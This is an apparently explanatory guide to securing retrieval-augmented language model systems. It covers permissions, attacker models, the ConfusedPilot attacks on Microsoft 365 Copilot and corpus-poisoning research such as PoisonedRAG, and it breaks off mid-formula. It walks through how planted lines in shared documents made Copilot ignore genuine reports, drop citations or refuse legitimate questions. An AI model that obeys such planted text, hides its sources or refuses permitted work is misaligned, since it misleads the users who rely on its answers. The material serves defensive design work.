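# Design guidelines for securing retrieval-augmented language model systems

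## How a retrieval-augmented system works and whom it trusts

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model application that searches a document collection for each query and answers from what it finds. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, it can draw only on its training data, which doesn't include last week's prices or a company's internal files, and it sometimes fills such gaps with plausible inventions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the retrieval approach to researchers at Facebook (now Meta), who introduced it in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its uses now range from medical question answering to office assistants that work from a company's mail and files.

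Someone who can write a document in the collection may be able to change the system's answers without access to the model itself, and someone who can ask questions may be able to see text that was never meant for them. How much either person can do depends on the checks the designers put between the documents and the answers.

### From document to answer

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) divides the work into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which answers queries. The offline phase starts when a program copies text from shared drives, mailboxes, wikis and sometimes public web pages into the corpus, the collection of documents that the system can search. The system is already trusting whoever wrote that text, meaning that it lets their text take effect without a check. For example, a program that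 copies a mailbox also copies whatever strangers have sent there.

Another program cuts each document into chunks, also called passages, which the system stores and retrieves as units. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues point out, an overlong chunk blurs its central idea and a very short one breaks up the meaning. OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, the documentation of a hosted service for such collections, lists a default of at most 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chunk with an overlap of 400, so most of a long document appears in two chunks. Chunks are stored outside the document's original folder, so they have an owner, a date or an access rule only if the program copied those across.

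An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The embeddings go into an index, a data structure used to find the ones closest to a query. FAISS, a software library for building indexes, does not track document ownership or write permissions. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) assigns responsibility for both to the surrounding system.

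The system embeds each query too and retrieves the *k* passages most similar to it, where the designer chooses *k*. Many systems add a keyword search and a reranker, a slower model that scores each passage together with the query and reorders the shortlist. OpenAI's file search tool for assistants does all of this by default, after rewriting the question, and passes up to 20 chunks to the language model. In newer designs, a language model also plans the search. Microsoft's "agentic retrieval" uses one to break a complex question into narrower queries. It also considers the conversation history, so earlier text can affect what the system looks up next.

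The system now combines the operator's instructions, the user's query and the retrieved passages into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The model is meant to obey only the trusted instructions, which come from the operator or the authorised user, and to use the rest as evidence. But the system usually just pastes the passages together, and *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that this step treats all retrieved text alike, whatever its source. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, using the context and its training.

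A simple system shows its answer on a screen, perhaps with links and images. An agent can also act, so its output may be a call to a tool that sends an email or updates a record. Links, image requests and tool calls are all outbound channels, meaning that data can leave the system through them.

### What the search measures

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one draws them as arrows. If the query's embedding is the list $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the passage's embedding is the list $b_1, \dots, b_n$, then

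$$\text{similarity}=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Many systems scale every embedding to length one beforehand, so they only need to compute the numerator. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) does this with lists of 384 numbers.

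The *Quickstart* for Sentence Transformers, a software library for embeddings, includes an example that scores sentences against a query about which planet is known as the Red Planet. A sentence about the iron minerals that colour the soil of Mars scores 0.6115, one about the size of Jupiter 0.4360, and one about photosynthesis 0.1893. These scores put the sentences in a sensible order, which is enough for a harmless topic.

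An invented case with three-number embeddings shows what the order leaves out. A sales clerk asks for the daily travel allowance in Norway, and the embedding of the query is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The corpus holds three passages, all with embeddings of length one:

| Passage | Who may read it | True? | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page: "The daily travel allowance for Norway is 900 kroner." | Everyone | No | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
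| Board file: "Directors visiting Norway receive a daily allowance of 1,600 kroner." | Directors | Yes | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.86 |
| Finance handbook: "Staff abroad claim the rate for their destination. Norway: 700 kroner." | Everyone | Yes | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |

The wiki page's score, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If *k* is 2, the model receives one false figure and one that the clerk has no right to see. The only passage that is both true and open to the clerk stays in the index. This happens without any malfunction, because the formula's only inputs are the two embeddings. Opening the board file to all staff would not change that file's score. Correcting the wiki page might change its score slightly, but only because the wording would be different.

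This follows from training, in which developers reward the retriever for placing a question near passages of similar meaning. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) gives two sentences about British telegraph legislation that differ in a single word, "Telegraph" in the true one and "Wireless" in the false one. The two sentences are the same in nearly everything a similarity score could respond to. High similarity does not guarantee relevance either, and *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) advises treating it as a signal for retrieval rather than as sufficient evidence that a passage bears on the query.

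Keyword search has the same limitation, which Arceo and Narsing (2026) call the relevance-authorization gap in *Securing the Agent*. Their formula for secure retrieval adds a permission test to the relevance test. The permission information has to come from outside the embeddings. According to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), systems commonly supply it through labels on documents or chunks, or through a separate index for each group of readers.

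### Integrity and confidentiality

If a colleague typed 900 into the wiki on purpose, to make inflated claims look correct, that would violate integrity, the property that only people with the proper authority can change what the system answers. This method is called corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering documents so that the system retrieves them and answers wrongly. The colleague may have broken no rule of the wiki, since it lets every employee edit. But permission to edit a page does not include authority to set the travel allowance, and the search cannot check whether an editor had that authority.

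The board file example concerns confidentiality, the property that information reaches only the people allowed to have it. The clerk caused a violation by asking an innocent question. The system can also reveal confidential information without quoting the file, for example by answering that directors get more than twice the staff rate.

An attack on a system's integrity can lead to a breach of confidentiality. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the system retrieves, and the model follows them as if an authorised party had given them. For example, a stranger's email might make an AI office assistant send out a private file. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also include attacks on availability, in which planted text makes the system refuse legitimate questions.

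### Permissions and the confused deputy

Conventional systems use an access-control list to decide who may open a file. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines this as a list of the principals authorised to access an object, where a principal is any entity to which a system grants rights. The list for the board file would name the directors. Designers also follow the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake or a takeover. A travel assistant that needs only the finance handbook should be unable to open the board file, so that no question can make it reveal the directors' rate.

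An assistant for the whole company is harder to confine because it serves people with different rights. Giving the search service an account that can read everything is a tempting shortcut, but security then depends on the service using that account properly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of how this goes wrong, an incident at the computing company Tymshare. The operators had given a compiler, a program that translates other programs into executable form, the right to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

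Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had its own rights and others borrowed from the user, with no way to specify which it was using. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem, with a hint about the statistics file. Stricter least privilege would have protected the billing records by removing the compiler's right to the billing file. But the compiler must still be able to write its statistics, so a user could name the statistics file as the output file and destroy that instead. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a token for it.

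A search service that uses its own broad account to read the board file for a clerk is a confused deputy, like the compiler. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists confused-deputy behaviour among the privacy attacks on retrieval-augmented systems, with Microsoft 365 Copilot as its example. Tools can have the same flaw. Arceo and Narsing note that agents often call tools with their own credentials rather than the user's.

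The language model is also a deputy. Even if it holds exactly the user's rights, it may use them on behalf of someone who wrote an email in its context. Checking the user's permissions does not prevent this, because the user is allowed to read the files in question. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler's code handled the statistics file and the user's file in different places, so its programmers could attach different rights to each. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. The article therefore puts more weight on limiting what a confused model can do, and passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

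### Four attackers

An outside attacker has no account on the system, so they write an email, a web page or a job application and wait for the system to take it in. David C's example is a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's assistant to approve the candidate. Outsiders cannot read the corpus and usually see no answers, so to steal anything they need an outbound channel that delivers it to them. Their chances of success depend heavily on the corpus. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the typical corpus as a curated collection with known sources and limited write access. A system that indexes incoming mail or searches the open web lacks both protections.

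An insider belongs to the organisation and can write documents in the corpus directly. *TriShieldRAG* points out that people without inside access can do the same if they have permission to edit a shared wiki page. The insider cannot alter the index software or the model, but does not need to, because planted passages can dominate the search results. If the search returns five passages, three planted ones that match the query make up a majority, and five fill the results. The insider can read whatever the job allows. Insiders can usually also query the system to see whether a planted page has affected the answer, and reword the page if it has not. A stronger attacker of this kind knows which embedding model the system uses and can calculate which wording will rank highest.

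A tenant is a customer or department whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system. It can read and write its own documents and send any query, including one with instructions for the model. Arceo and Narsing design their defence against a tenant who uses such queries to obtain someone else's data. A tenant sees its own answers and how long they take to arrive. If the system keeps earlier work in a shared cache, this timing can reveal what other people have recently asked. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and cache attacks from their threat model, so a system that follows their design needs a separate defence against them.

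The last attacker is a permitted user who extracts too much. *Connect the Dots* (2026) models one who cannot write to the corpus and sees only finished answers, without similarity scores or document identifiers. This user chooses each question based on earlier answers to reach documents that have not yet come up, aiming to copy as much of the collection as possible without being noticed. A pharmacist, for example, may be entitled to look up any drug in a commercial database but not to copy the whole database. An access-control list would allow these requests because it checks each one separately, and each is legitimate.

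These attackers come in at different places, so a check that stops one can be useless against the next. Xu and colleagues accordingly pair each point of attack with a layer of defence at the same point. Taken step by step, the pipeline calls for these principles:

| Point in the pipeline | Principle |
|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Admit a document only with provenance: a verifiable record of who wrote it, where it came from and how it has changed |
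| Chunking and embedding | Copy the source's permissions to every chunk, and guard embeddings as closely as the text |
| Index and caches | Keep tenants apart, and make every deletion reach every copy |
| Search | Test the asker's permission as well as the passage's relevance |
| Assembling the context | Mark retrieved text as data that carries no authority |
| Generation | Let no single passage decide the answer |
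| Output and tool use | Limit the model's rights to those of the least trusted author in its context, and close outbound channels that the task does not need |
| Repeated queries | Limit what one user can gather over many permitted answers |

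## Five attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and their causes

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's own files and mail, so any colleague who can share a file is a possible attacker. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes five attacks that such an insider could use to make Copilot give false answers, refuse to answer or keep using deleted text. The paper traces these attacks to three causes in the design of retrieval-augmented systems, and its account of the causes is more convincing than its measurements.

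### The set-up and a failed attempt

The researchers stored their test files in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for keeping and sharing company documents. They generated the files from HotpotQA, a public question-answering dataset, and arranged them in 500 folders of 1,000 files each. They assume the attacker is an employee who can put a document on the company drive and share it with colleagues, but who cannot alter the victim's question, break into accounts or change the model.

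An invented company illustrates the attacks. Alice, a regional sales manager, reports that fleece jacket revenue rose in every part of the region and recommends expanding. Eve, a saleswoman under Alice, writes a rival report that gives much lower revenue figures, shows revenue falling instead of rising, and recommends closing the region down. Bob, the executive sales director, then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

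Eve's first attempt failed because a false document alone was not enough. Copilot gave Bob both versions, each with a link to a report, so he would probably notice the contradiction and ask who wrote each one. Unlike in the travel allowance example, where the correct passage never reached the model, both passages reached it here and its answer showed the disagreement.

The printed answer attributes Eve's percentage falls to her report, but puts them next to dollar amounts from Alice's report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not comment on this mixture, which also appears in the answers to the successful attacks. Either the researchers copied the answers carelessly, or the model was still taking numbers from a report it was supposedly ignoring.

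### What the attacks did

Eve next added a line to the false report giving it precedence over all other documents. Copilot then answered from that report alone and never mentioned Alice's. The line worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report. Eve needed no permissions for anyone else's files, because the model received her line in the same text as its real instructions. This is an indirect prompt injection that only changes which evidence Bob sees and steals no data.

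The answer still linked to Eve's report, and the link could expose her. So she added a request not to cite the document, using privacy as the excuse, and Copilot gave the false figures without a source. Bob could either trust an answer he had no way to check or discard it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues add that readers may assume an answer without links comes from the model's general knowledge and find it more credible.

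In another version, Eve marked the false report as confidential, and Copilot declined to answer Bob's question, although Alice's report contained the answer. The researchers suggest that either the mark triggers Copilot's content filter or the language model treats everything in its context as confidential once one document carries the mark. They did not test which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether a designer would need to fix the filter or the way the model handles its context.

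The other two attacks rely on old copies. Eve shares a false report, waits until Copilot has indexed it and deletes the file. For a short time, Copilot still answers from the stored text and gives a dead link. In the printed example, Copilot names Alice as the author. Eve's report contains no line about precedence this time, yet the answer leaves out the percentage rises and expansion plan in Alice's report, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not explain why.

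The same delay can expose confidential information. Suppose someone shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before anyone opens it. On an ordinary file server, nothing would have leaked. But Copilot may have indexed the text in the meantime, and could then include it in an answer to an employee who was never meant to see it. Copilot runs a compliance check on each answer before showing it, but the researchers say this check does not test whether the source still exists.

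False answers can also remain in a company's files after the document they came from is deleted. If Bob saves Copilot's answer in a planning memo, the company has a new file containing the false figures, written in good faith by a director. Copilot indexes that file like any other and may use it to answer the next person. Eve can now delete the original, and if Copilot gave no citation, nothing in Bob's memo links the figures to her. RoyChowdhury and colleagues combined two attacks by deleting the false report after it had suppressed the genuine one. The wider spread through a company is a scenario they did not measure.

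### How quickly the attacks worked

To time the attacks, the researchers asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and noted when the answer changed. They varied the number of genuine documents on the topic and the number of malicious ones.

| Attack | 100 genuine documents, 1 malicious | 500 genuine documents, 50 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress other sources | 74 s | 406 s |
| Suppress citations | 213 s | 687 s |
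| Cause refusals | 284 s | 712 s |
| Suppress citations, with other sources already suppressed | 38 s | 107 s |
| Cause refusals, with other sources already suppressed | 57 s | 138 s |

RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the longer delays to the larger number of documents that Copilot has to index and retrieve. This is plausible, but Copilot is a closed product, so they could only time it from outside. One result fits the explanation poorly. With 500 genuine documents and 5 malicious ones, suppressing other sources took 336 seconds when the attacker had access to all the genuine documents and 587 seconds when the attacker had access to half of them. It is unclear why the attacker's access should affect the delay when another user submits the query.

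The table's first column shows that a single malicious document among a hundred genuine ones was enough to change the answer. This is worrying for a designer, because outnumbering the attacker's documents gives no protection if the model follows an instruction in one of them to disregard the rest. The researchers report no attack success rate, so their figures show how soon an answer changed, but not how often the attack would work with other questions or on other days.

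Copilot could still use deleted material in text answers for 42 to 183 seconds. It used a false report for 42 seconds after Eve deleted the file, or for 74 seconds if Eve removed only the false passage. For confidential material, these times were 164 and 183 seconds. When asked to write a new document, Copilot used removed passages for 39 seconds if they were false and 143 seconds if they were confidential, but it could not use a deleted file.

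An attacker would therefore have to ask within about three minutes. The confidentiality scenario involves an owner who withdraws access, but the researchers timed deletions. The two can behave differently, because a system may hold an old copy of a text and still check the reader's current permissions before using it. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's index shows users only content they are allowed to access. If that check uses live permissions, withdrawing access would take effect immediately. The documentation does not specify a delay for deletions.

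The delay can be much longer for material that a company connects to Copilot from outside sources. Microsoft warns that permission changes in these sources may take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM503570* (2025) describes a remedy. Copilot used to copy permissions only during a full pass over the source, by default once a day for most sources, but can now copy them more often.

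### Three causes

RoyChowdhury and colleagues blame the lack of separation between instructions and data for the three attacks that use planted instructions. Nothing in the context reliably marks where Bob's request ends and Eve's report begins. The same weakness led David C to call the model a confusable deputy.

The two attacks involving deleted material stem from a trade-off between speed and security. Copilot searches a prebuilt index because checking every document for each question would be slow and expensive. Documents and permissions change constantly, but the index reflects those changes only after a delay. The researchers think this trade-off is acceptable where the documents are public or barely confidential, or where people treat the answers as non-binding advice.

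The remaining cause of these attacks is that nothing inside the language model enforces security. Operating systems, programming languages and hardware can track who may read what and where data flows. A language model is a black box in this respect, so a designer can control only its inputs and outputs.

This last cause is true but explains less than the other two. Bob was allowed to read both reports, so a model that enforced reading permissions perfectly would still have given him Eve's false figures. Copilot lacked an integrity rule to prevent a saleswoman's document from affecting whether the director sees the manager's. The project's website, *ConfusedPilot*, mainly blames companies' poor access control. That explains the confidential file shared by mistake, but not Eve's false report, which she shared with colleagues in the ordinary way. The website also mentions the same problem in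 other retrieval-augmented systems, built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but gives no measurements.

### Should a model ever follow a retrieved instruction?

RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, giving the model separate inputs for instructions and data and having it obey only the instruction input, would make it fail at some legitimate tasks. For example, a user might ask for a summary of last season's sales report that follows the method in a retrieved tutorial. To do this, the model has to follow the tutorial's instructions, even though they are in retrieved text.

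Some researchers accept that trade-off. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), for instance, adopts the rule that a model should never follow instructions in data. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much usefulness AI agents can lose. Each of its 60 tasks requires at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request that customers log in before paying. GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks with no defence, but only 10% with PIGuard, which detects injected instructions, and none with a similar detector from the company ProtectAI. Li and colleagues found that both detectors had trouble telling helpful instructions from malicious ones.

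CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text, also completed none of the tasks, though no attack succeeded against it either. This is weaker support for the tutorial objection because every task also required the agent to change its plan along the way, and Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to the fixed plan. The best compromise was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, which completed 55% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks on it succeeded in 9% of cases, but they used one stock technique, so an attacker who adapted to the defence could well do better.

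The objection succeeds against a blanket ban, but it doesn't show that a retrieved document needs any authority of its own. A user who asks for the tutorial's method gives the tutorial its authority, and only for that task. *SpanGuard* (2026) turns this into a test. A third party's instruction counts as authorised only if the user's task delegates that decision to the third party, and only within the limits of that delegation. Under this test, the system may follow the tutorial when arranging the summary, but it may not follow Eve's line about precedence, because Bob asked for sales figures and never let any document determine which reports to consult. Checking only whether an instruction is relevant to the user's task, an idea in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), looks less safe here, since Eve's line is about the figures Bob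 wanted.

Delegation is still open to attack, because Eve may have written the tutorial. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests a method of marking text as data inside the model. With this method, attacks succeeded only when the developer had explicitly told the model to use the data as instructions. The model then carried out the planted steps with the developer's authority.

One way to limit the damage is to enforce permissions outside the model. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a design in which permissions carry a cryptographic signature and a separate check compares every action with them. A document can't add to the permissions, since its author can't forge the signature. If Eve's tutorial included a step that emailed a finance file to someone outside the permitted list, the check would block the email even if the model followed the instruction. But the design does not prevent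 data from influencing which permitted action the model chooses. Bob may read either of the two sales reports, so the check would not control which one the model uses, and Eve's false sales figures would remain in his answer.

### Do the proposed defences amount to guidelines?

RoyChowdhury and colleagues promise design guidelines in their abstract, but their section on defences is only two short paragraphs, and they did not test either defence it suggests against their own attacks. The first is to check retrieved documents and prompts for malicious text, for example with Microsoft's detector Prompt Shields, though they concede that detectors miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. The second is information flow control inside the model, which labels data by trust and secrecy and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. They say nobody had yet built a monitor that does this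 inside a language model as it runs.

The paper's introduction also mentions better cache management, but the section on defences does not discuss it, so the paper lists no remedy for the attacks that use deleted material. Its remark on where a delayed index is tolerable comes closest to a usable guideline. A designer could apply it by sorting collections by sensitivity and keeping the index of the sensitive ones up to date with their sources. The refusal attack also suggests a rule that the paper does not state, which is that a confidentiality mark in one document should restrict only that document.

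Mandy (2024) gives a fuller list in *ConfusedPilot*, a post for Symmetry Systems, the company led by the paper's senior author. The list includes limits on who may upload or edit documents, regular audits, separate storage for sensitive data and human review of important answers. This is sound advice for any company with shared files, but little of it concerns how to build the retrieval system.

Two outside experts gave more specific advice. Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys told ITPro that internal knowledge bases should record each document's lineage and its approval for use in retrieval. That would have hindered Eve, whose report nobody had approved as a source of sales figures. In The Stack, David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro recommended a closed collection that ordinary users cannot add instructions to, ideally holding only information that every user may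 see. Nobody could then expose a confidential file through Copilot, but a company assistant would lose access to much of the information that makes it useful.

### Microsoft's response

Mandy writes that Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the attacks at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. The Stack asked Microsoft for comment and printed no reply. Microsoft does not seem to have responded publicly to the paper, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the five attacks on a newer version of Copilot. Other researchers have since found different ways to make Copilot follow planted instructions. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack through an outsider's email, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes one through an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Microsoft has patched some later flaws, including those in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365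 at DEF CON*.

Microsoft's general policy indicates how it would rank Eve's attacks. Microsoft (2025) assumes that some injections will get past its defences and tries to prevent them from doing harm. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action that the user did not intend. On Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems, an injection that lets an attacker take another user's data or act with that user's privileges is "Critical" if the victim does not have to do anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click. The scale assigns no severity to an injection that only manipulates the output, even if the output persuades a sales director to close a profitable region.

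## Checking the origin of documents before they are indexed

Eve's false sales report reached Copilot's index because she could share a file, and the system did not check whether she had any authority over regional sales figures. A designer can decide which documents may enter the corpus before they are indexed, record where each one came from, and keep that record attached to every chunk and every answer that uses the chunk. Xu and colleagues found few defences at this stage, although most of the attacks they surveyed start there.

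### How a planted passage succeeds

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack that requires adding only a few passages to the corpus. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model, and in the paper's black-box setting can't access the retriever either.

For *M* target questions $Q_i$ with chosen answers $R_i$, the attacker wants a set of passages $\Gamma$ that maximises

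$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean corpus, $\mathcal{E}$ stands for the passages the search returns, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The expression is the attack success rate. Maximising it directly is very hard, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions for each passage. The search must retrieve the passage, and the model must give the false answer when that passage is its only context.

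These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank near the top but might not change the model's answer. The researchers therefore write each passage in two parts, one that makes the false claim and one that makes the passage similar to the question without weakening that claim.

With five malicious passages per question, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. The corpus held 2,681,468 clean texts, but its size gave little protection because the search returns only a handful of texts, and the attacker only has to get passages into that handful.

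That result is now mainly of historical interest, since the tests used models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. An attacker also needs fewer than five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, and presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single document. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) also plants one document per question. Its attack became less successful as the corpus grew and more genuine passages competed to be retrieved, so a larger corpus gives some protection against a single planted document.

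### An admission process

All these attacks require the attacker to get text into the corpus. To see how a system could prevent this, suppose the finance department in the travel example raises the Norwegian allowance from 700 to 750 kroner. The new handbook page first goes to a gate, a program between the document loader and the index.

The gate first authenticates the writer and checks that they may publish rules on travel allowances. The wiki had no such check, so a colleague was able to add the figure of 900 kroner. The gate then computes a hash of the page, a short value that changes if any byte of the page changes. The finance department signs the hash with its private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

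Next, the gate assigns a trust level, which should depend on the subject. The handbook, for example, is authoritative on allowances but not on jacket sales. The gate also logs the new version next to the old one, so that an operator can see who changed the figure and restore the earlier page. Pages from sources that anyone can edit, such as the wiki or incoming mail, stay in quarantine outside the searchable corpus until someone responsible for the subject approves them.

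Quarantine takes the most staff time, because much of what makes a company assistant useful is in the wiki and email, and someone has to read each document before it is indexed. A company without enough reviewers could search unapproved pages separately and label any answer drawn from them. The label would at least warn users that no one had approved the source.

It will also be some time before every document is signed. In *RAGShield*, a design for government services, Patil (2026) acknowledges that most government documents have no signing infrastructure, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register.

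A signature on the whole document is of limited use once the system has cut it into chunks. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *RAGtrap*, therefore have the gate sign a separate record for each chunk. Leaving out minor details, the record is

$$r=(\text{address},\ \text{source},\ h,\ \text{detector verdicts},\ \text{time}),\qquad h=\text{SHA-256}(\text{chunk}),$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and the source is the party that supplied the text. Two pages on one compromised website have different addresses but the same source. To verify a chunk, the system must check the signature on *r* and also recompute the hash of the stored text and compare it with *h*. Without the second check, someone could attach a genuine record to a different text and the signature would still be valid.

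### What a signature proves

If both checks pass, the gate admitted exactly this text from the named source, and nobody has changed the text or its record since. The text may still be false. Someone else may also have taken over the source, because a gate that collects web pages can only sign what it finds at an address. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a study of two public image datasets that listed web addresses, some on expired domains. An attacker could have registered those domains for $60 and controlled 0.01% of each dataset.

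A dishonest insider is a bigger problem, because the insider holds a valid key. The first version of Patil's paper tested this on 500 passages and 200 queries from Natural Questions:

| Attacker | Attack success with no defence | With signature checks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Forger of signatures | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Insider who also plants supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% |

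Signatures stopped everyone who lacked a signing key. They had no effect on insiders with a key, which was predictable without an experiment because an insider can sign a false document.

Patil's full system also compares new documents with trusted ones and looks for contradictions, and it stopped all four attackers. This is a modest achievement, because the attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time even with no defence, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG. Comparing documents this way also depends on the existing corpus being clean. When 10% of it was already false, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time.

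The system did worst when an insider edited existing documents instead of adding new ones, for example by changing the year 1788 to 1789. These attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time because the contradiction check treated the edited documents as part of the trusted baseline. Patil recommends recording each document's hash at deployment and requiring fresh approval for any change. That approval should come from a second person, so that the insider can't approve their own edit.

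### Expert votes and proofs

*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a second person to a community of experts. It divides the corpus into subject communities, each with its own database and blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite. A member proposes a document with its sources, and the other experts compare the two and vote. If at least 70% of the members approve, the document enters the database and the log records hashes of the document and its sources.

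The vote is secret. Each member encrypts a vote *v*, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, as the pair $(g^{r},\,g^{v}A^{r})$, where *g* is a public number, *A* is the group's public key and *r* is a random number that the member picks. Multiplying all the pairs together gives

$$\left(g^{\sum r},\; g^{\sum v}A^{\sum r}\right),$$

which is an encryption of the number of approvals. The members jointly decrypt only this product, so they learn the total without seeing any individual vote. The decryption uses every member's private key, though, so as written a single absent member could hold up a decision.

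D-RAG also hides who proposed the document. Proposers prove that they belong to the community without revealing who they are, as in double-blind peer review. This protects an unpopular but correct proposal, but it conflicts with tracking provenance. If a document turns out to be false, nobody can look up its proposer and re-examine everything else that person submitted.

Andersen and colleagues measured how well language models rank documents by relevance and how fast the protocol runs, but they didn't try to poison the corpus, so their experiments provide little evidence about security. The cryptography for a proposal and vote took under 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members, excluding the experts' reading time. For a company with one finance department, ordinary two-person approval and a signed log would give most of the benefit. A blockchain makes more sense where several organisations share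 a corpus and none trusts the others to run it.

Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol that Shivani Shukla and Himanshu Joshi published in 2025, extends the record from the document to the answer. In a talk about it, Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the speaker explains that each segment of a document receives a cryptographic code, which lets an investigator trace an answer back to its source. If someone has tampered with a segment since it was registered, the system can decline to answer. The speaker says the method can't detect text that was already corrupt when it was registered. The speaker also hopes to stop 58–60% of attacks, but this figure is not a measured result.

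Other designs secure different steps in the same process. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) specifies portable receipts that record an answer's cited evidence in a form an auditor can check. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes VeriRAG, which proves that the search ran correctly. On a 37-gigabyte dataset, the proof took 96 seconds to produce and 3 seconds to verify. Such proofs help a customer who doesn't trust the company running the search, but they wouldn't have helped Bob, since Copilot's search did find Eve's report.

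### Detecting false documents by their content

A signature can't show whether a text is true, so the system can also inspect the text itself. One common check measures perplexity, which is how improbable the wording is under a language model. Another paraphrases the document before retrieval. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that these checks rely on planted text reading unnaturally or depending on exact wording that a paraphrase would break. Zou and colleagues tested both against the PoisonedRAG attack and found them insufficient.

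A more targeted detector, GMTP, masks the words that contribute most to a passage's retrieval score and estimates how likely those words are in context. Improbable words suggest that someone chose them to manipulate the search. Kapelinski and Kreutz report that GMTP's developers claim it filters out more than 90% of poisoned content. GMTP checks search results rather than documents awaiting indexing, but an admission gate could store GMTP's findings in the chunk's record.

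Detectors of this kind work only if the planted text looks odd, and attackers now write text that doesn't. In *SilentRetrieval*, human raters judged 14.7% of planted documents suspicious, against 7.3% of genuine ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.064), but the test could only have detected a larger one, so the result doesn't prove that the two are indistinguishable. Even if the difference is real, the raters failed to flag about 85% of the planted documents.

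*RAGuard* (2026) describes a layered defence against false facts. It explicitly excludes hidden instructions, attacks on opinions, large numbers of irrelevant passages, and attackers who use the retriever's internals to optimise their text. Eve's line about precedence would therefore be out of scope.

Small changes to numbers are especially hard to detect from embeddings. The later version of Patil's paper gives a bound for embedding models that average over the tokens of a passage. If a passage has *n* tokens and an edit replaces *t* of them, then

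$$\lVert \text{new embedding}-\text{old embedding}\rVert\;\le\;\frac{t}{n}\,B,$$

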